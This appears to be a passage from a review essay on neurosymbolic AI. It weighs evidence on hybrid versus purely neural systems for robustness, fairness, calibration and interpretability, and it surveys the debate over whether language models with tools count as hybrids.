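The hybrid was not robust on the leaf task, even though the task used concepts that anyone can see in the picture. Under attack, its accuracy fell to between 18% and 26%, depending on *k*, compared with 34.5% for the neural system. The speech task showed the same pattern. With *k* = 15, the hybrid was slightly more accurate than the neural system without an attack (87.7% against 86.2%), but under attack its accuracy fell to 13%, less than half the neural system's.

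Rules also reduced the need for training data only where they stated an exact operation. With 5% of the training data, the hybrid added three digits correctly 91.7% of the time, compared with 17.8% for the neural system. On the photographs, with the same share of the data, the neural system scored 41.1% and the hybrid 30.1%.

The only evidence on fairness comes from speech, where the measure was the gap in accuracy between speakers from common and rarer groups in the training data. The gap was 6.5 points for the neural system and 11.2 points for the hybrid with *k* = 3. The hybrid's gap shrank steadily as *k* grew, reaching 2.6 points with *k* = 20. In separate runs with less training data, the hybrid's gap was one or two points smaller than the neural system's. These results are encouraging, but they cover only one task, and a developer who chose a small *k* to save time would have made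 the system less fair than the network alone.

On average, calibration followed accuracy fairly closely. But Richards and colleagues also measured the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any range of confidence, and the hybrids usually did worse on this measure, even on arithmetic. On the task of counting 3s and 4s in five images, the largest gap was 65 points for the hybrid and 32 for the neural system. They attribute this to the hybrid's output probabilities, which need not add up to 1. A range with only a few images can also produce a large gap by chance. Still, an operator who wants to pass doubtful cases to a person needs confidence scores that are reliable in every range.

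### A shortcut in plain view

The program for the Pathfinder task correctly treated two dots as connected if a chain of links joined them. But when Richards and colleagues plotted the concepts the hybrid had learned, they found no trace of the images' dots and lines. The network output the same circuit of links for every image and switched a single dot on or off to produce the answer. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this reasoning shortcut, because the hybrid scored 73.4% and the neural system 72.6%.

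The attack then reduced the hybrid to 0.7%. Richards and colleagues conclude that shortcuts make systems more vulnerable. This is plausible, since an attacker who can flip one dot controls the answer, but the evidence comes from a single task. The hybrids for leaves and speech were also easier to attack than the neural systems, and nobody reported shortcuts there. To show that the shortcut caused the weakness, researchers would have to train the same hybrid with correct concepts and attack it again.

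The plots support the claim that hybrids are easier to inspect. The neural system may have been using an equally silly trick, but no comparable plot of it exists. However, Richards and colleagues did not score interpretability. They ranked hybrids higher on it because hybrids produce readable intermediate results, and on Pathfinder those results were false. The intermediate results are useful only if a person looks at them.

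### Damaged and unfamiliar data

Rules might also help when the training data are poor. Rafanelli, Magnini and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study on the Robustness of Knowledge Injection Techniques*, tested this by deleting training examples, adding noise to the data, or changing labels at random. They used data on breast cancer, DNA sequences and incomes, and tested three ways of putting rules into a network. KBANN builds the whole network from the rules, KINS attaches rule-shaped modules to an ordinary network, and KILL penalizes the network during training for breaking the rules.

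For each combination, they calculated how well accuracy held up as the damage increased, then divided the result by the same network's result without rules. A ratio above 1 means the rules helped.

| Damage to the training data | Combinations in which rules helped | Lowest and highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted examples | 6 of 9 | 0.84 to 1.05 |
| Noise | 3 of 9 | 0.995 to 1.01 |
| Changed labels | 4 of 9 | 0.95 to 1.67 |

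The rules helped in 13 of 27 combinations, and in 24 of the 27 they changed the result by no more than 5% in either direction. Both the best and the worst ratio came from KBANN on the DNA data. When labels were changed 90% of the time, the correct label became the rarest of the three, and the other networks fell to about 20% accuracy. KBANN kept nearly 70% because it stays close to its rules. Staying close to them made it do worse when examples were missing, because the rules recognised only one of the three classes well. How much a network should rely on its rules therefore depends on whether the rules or the data are better, and a developer often doesn't know that in advance.

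These experiments damaged the training data. *Distribution shift* is a different problem, in which a system receives inputs unlike those it learned from. The corrupted images in the first table are one test of it, and the hybrids were ahead on arithmetic and roughly level on leaves. Lappin's *Neuro-symbolic Models in AI* describes another test, by Cunnington and colleagues, of a system in which a neural network labels images and a separate logic program learns rules from those labels. When the researchers rotated some of the images, this system remained accurate at higher levels of rotation than systems without the logic program, on tasks such as recognising valid sudoku grids. Sudoku is a favourable test, though, because its rules can expose most misread digits.

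### What researchers measure

Reviews of the field can't settle how hybrid systems compare with purely neural ones, because most of the work they cover doesn't measure this. In *Neuro-Symbolic methods for Trustworthy AI*, Michel--Delétie and Sarker screened the papers from leading AI conferences in 2021 and 2022 and found 54 that used neurosymbolic methods mainly for trustworthiness. Of these, 52 were about interpretability, one was about fairness and one was about safety.

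Michel--Delétie and Sarker left out papers primarily about robustness, so their review does not show that researchers neglected it. On interpretability, they found that papers often do not check whether an explanation matches how the system reached its decision, and that only a few tested their explanations on users. Michel--Delétie and Sarker also cite evidence that explanations can make people rely on a system too much, even when the explanations aren't very useful.

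An earlier review, *Is Neuro-Symbolic AI Meeting its Promise in Natural Language Processing?* (Hamilton, Nayak and colleagues, 2022), examined 59 studies of language tasks against five goals: reasoning, generalising beyond the training data, interpretability, learning from little data, and transfer to new domains. Systems that compile logic into the network met the most goals. The choice of knowledge representation or network type made no clear difference. The studies also used different definitions of "reasoning", and over 80% lacked source code or details of the computing environment, which makes their results hard to reproduce. The review predates the wide use of language models, so it is mainly of historical interest, but studies with different definitions are still hard to compare.

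Agiollo and Omicini, in *Measuring Trustworthiness in Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, argue that testing the parts of a hybrid separately would not be enough even if everyone agreed on definitions. They start from the European Union's seven requirements for trustworthy AI and ask what each one means for a hybrid. The symbolic part is mostly verifiable and stable by design, and the neural part is neither. When the two are joined, the rules may make the network more stable, or the network may pass unreliable facts to the rules. The effect on robustness, bias and energy use therefore depends on how the parts are connected, so developers have to measure it in the combined system.

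In the Pathfinder hybrid, for example, the program was correct, and the fault was in the meaning the network's outputs had within it.

### The case for hybrids and the case against

In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) argue for hybrids and against the idea that "scaling is all you need", meaning that larger networks with more data will eventually do everything. They argue that a network can't guarantee it will follow a rule, because it assigns some probability to outputs that break the rule. This is a serious concern wherever a single violation does harm. They also argue that a solver that can draw a conclusion about cats and dogs can draw the same conclusion about any other pair of names, whereas a network may do well on problems that resemble its training data and fail on slight variations. They call neurosymbolic AI probably necessary but not sufficient, and acknowledge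 that networks trained with rules may still break those rules or learn something unintended.

Artur d'Avila Garcez, in *Neurosymbolic AI: Towards Sound Reasoning and Causal Learning and the Road to AGI* (December 2025), proposes a cycle instead of a fixed division of labour. Developers extract rules from a partly trained network, reason about them formally, and train the corrected rules back into a smaller network. His example is the relation "greater than". A network might learn from pictures of a few towers of blocks that if one tower is taller than a second, and the second is taller than a third, the first is taller than the third. Once written as a rule, this applies to any number of towers and to handwritten numbers.

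D'Avila Garcez also argues that symbolic rules stop errors from accumulating, because a chain such as "A implies B, B implies C" holds over any number of steps. The deductions are valid, but an extracted rule only approximates the network, and if it is wrong about some cases, the chain will pass the mistake on. He describes extraction as the main bottleneck of the method and thinks it may be impossible for networks as large as today's language models.

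Other researchers expect general neural networks to make hand-written rules unnecessary. Hamilton and colleagues quote Yoshua Bengio's position from a 2019 debate with Marcus, that "sequential reasoning can be performed while staying in a deep learning framework". Geoffrey Hinton said in 2020 that deep learning would be able to do everything. The photograph task shows the appeal of this view. Someone had to choose eleven concepts to separate ten classes, and the result was worse than letting the network learn the classes directly. A network can also learn from examples the exceptions that a rule's author didn't think of, such as female deer.

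Claims about what neural networks can't do have gone out of date quickly. Belle and Marcus rely partly on a 2022 study of planning and on 2025 studies from Apple and Salesforce, all of which examined models that newer ones have since replaced. They also cite AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, Google DeepMind systems that pair a language model with a symbolic engine and reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. A year later, Google DeepMind reported a gold-medal result from a version of its Gemini model that worked entirely in ordinary language. By July 2026, systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu had scored full marks, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*.

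It is therefore no longer credible that a network needs a symbolic engine to do long, exact reasoning. d'Avila Garcez's verdict that scaling "has failed" looks premature for the same reason. The argument about guarantees holds up better because it never depended on how capable networks are. A gold medal is evidence that a model is usually right about hard problems, but we can't tell from it which answers are wrong.

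Lappin takes a position between the two camps by distinguishing two kinds of hybrid. In the first, developers build symbols into the network itself, for example by adding the grammatical structure of sentences to a language model. Adding such structure to BERT, an early language model, mostly raised scores by only one or two points, and Lappin notes that such gains tend to shrink as the ordinary network gets more training data. He suggests that networks store regularities in a spread-out form that symbols don't fit into easily. One of his examples does show a larger gain. A network that outlines aneurysms in brain scans improved its overlap with the correct outline from 0.916 to 0.968, which removed more than half of the remaining error.

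In the second kind, the network and the symbolic program stay separate and communicate through an interface, and Lappin finds the results more hopeful. GPT-4o did much better on hard optimisation problems, such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities, when it wrote the problem as a program for an exact solver. Llama 3.1 70B did not do well with the same solver, so this approach still needs a model that can write the program correctly. Lappin calls his preference for keeping the network and the symbolic program separate a conjecture.

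It also conflicts with the review by Hamilton and colleagues, in which systems with logic compiled into the network met the most goals. Both findings can hold if compiled systems meet more goals but gain little accuracy. Scallop doesn't fit neatly into either of Lappin's categories, because its program stays separate but the network learns through it.

### Does a language model with tools count?

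Much of this dispute depends on what counts as neurosymbolic. Language models now routinely write code, run it and use the result, and Belle and Marcus count this use of a code interpreter as neurosymbolic. They cite a 2025 post by Marcus, *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, for the complaint that people sometimes fail to acknowledge the role of these tools and so credit the language model with reasoning abilities it lacks. In a footnote, they grant that a Python interpreter may not count in quite the same way as a solver, but they don't resolve the question.

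d'Avila Garcez draws the line with more care. A network does not become neurosymbolic because somebody wrote it in Python, or because it takes in words and produces words. An agent that generates code does become neurosymbolic, in his view, once it is combined with symbolic manipulation. Michel--Delétie and Sarker used a similar test for their review, in which symbols had to play an active part in the system and could not merely be its output.

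Language-model agents wrote computer-checked proofs in 2026, and whether these count as a success for hybrid systems depends on how "hybrid" is defined. They are the greatest success hybrids have had if the definition includes agents that use tools. Under a narrower definition, which requires hand-written knowledge of the subject, the proofs show that general models can manage without such knowledge. Advocates who adopt the broad definition, however, also have to count every agent that runs harmful code as a neurosymbolic failure. d'Avila Garcez traces the safety concerns about agents to their running code whose consequences nobody has formally specified.

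The definition also affects what a comparison measures. An experiment that compares a language model that has a solver with one that doesn't may be comparing two hybrids if the second model can call a code interpreter. The small networks that Richards and colleagues used had no such tools, so their comparison did include a purely neural system, but those networks are less like the systems people use now.

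The tools grouped under the label "neurosymbolic" differ in what they check. Lean and a policy solver at least check an answer against explicit rules, but a Python interpreter enforces no rules about the problem. If a model writes a program that adds a customer's discount to the bill instead of subtracting it, the interpreter will do the arithmetic correctly and return the wrong total.
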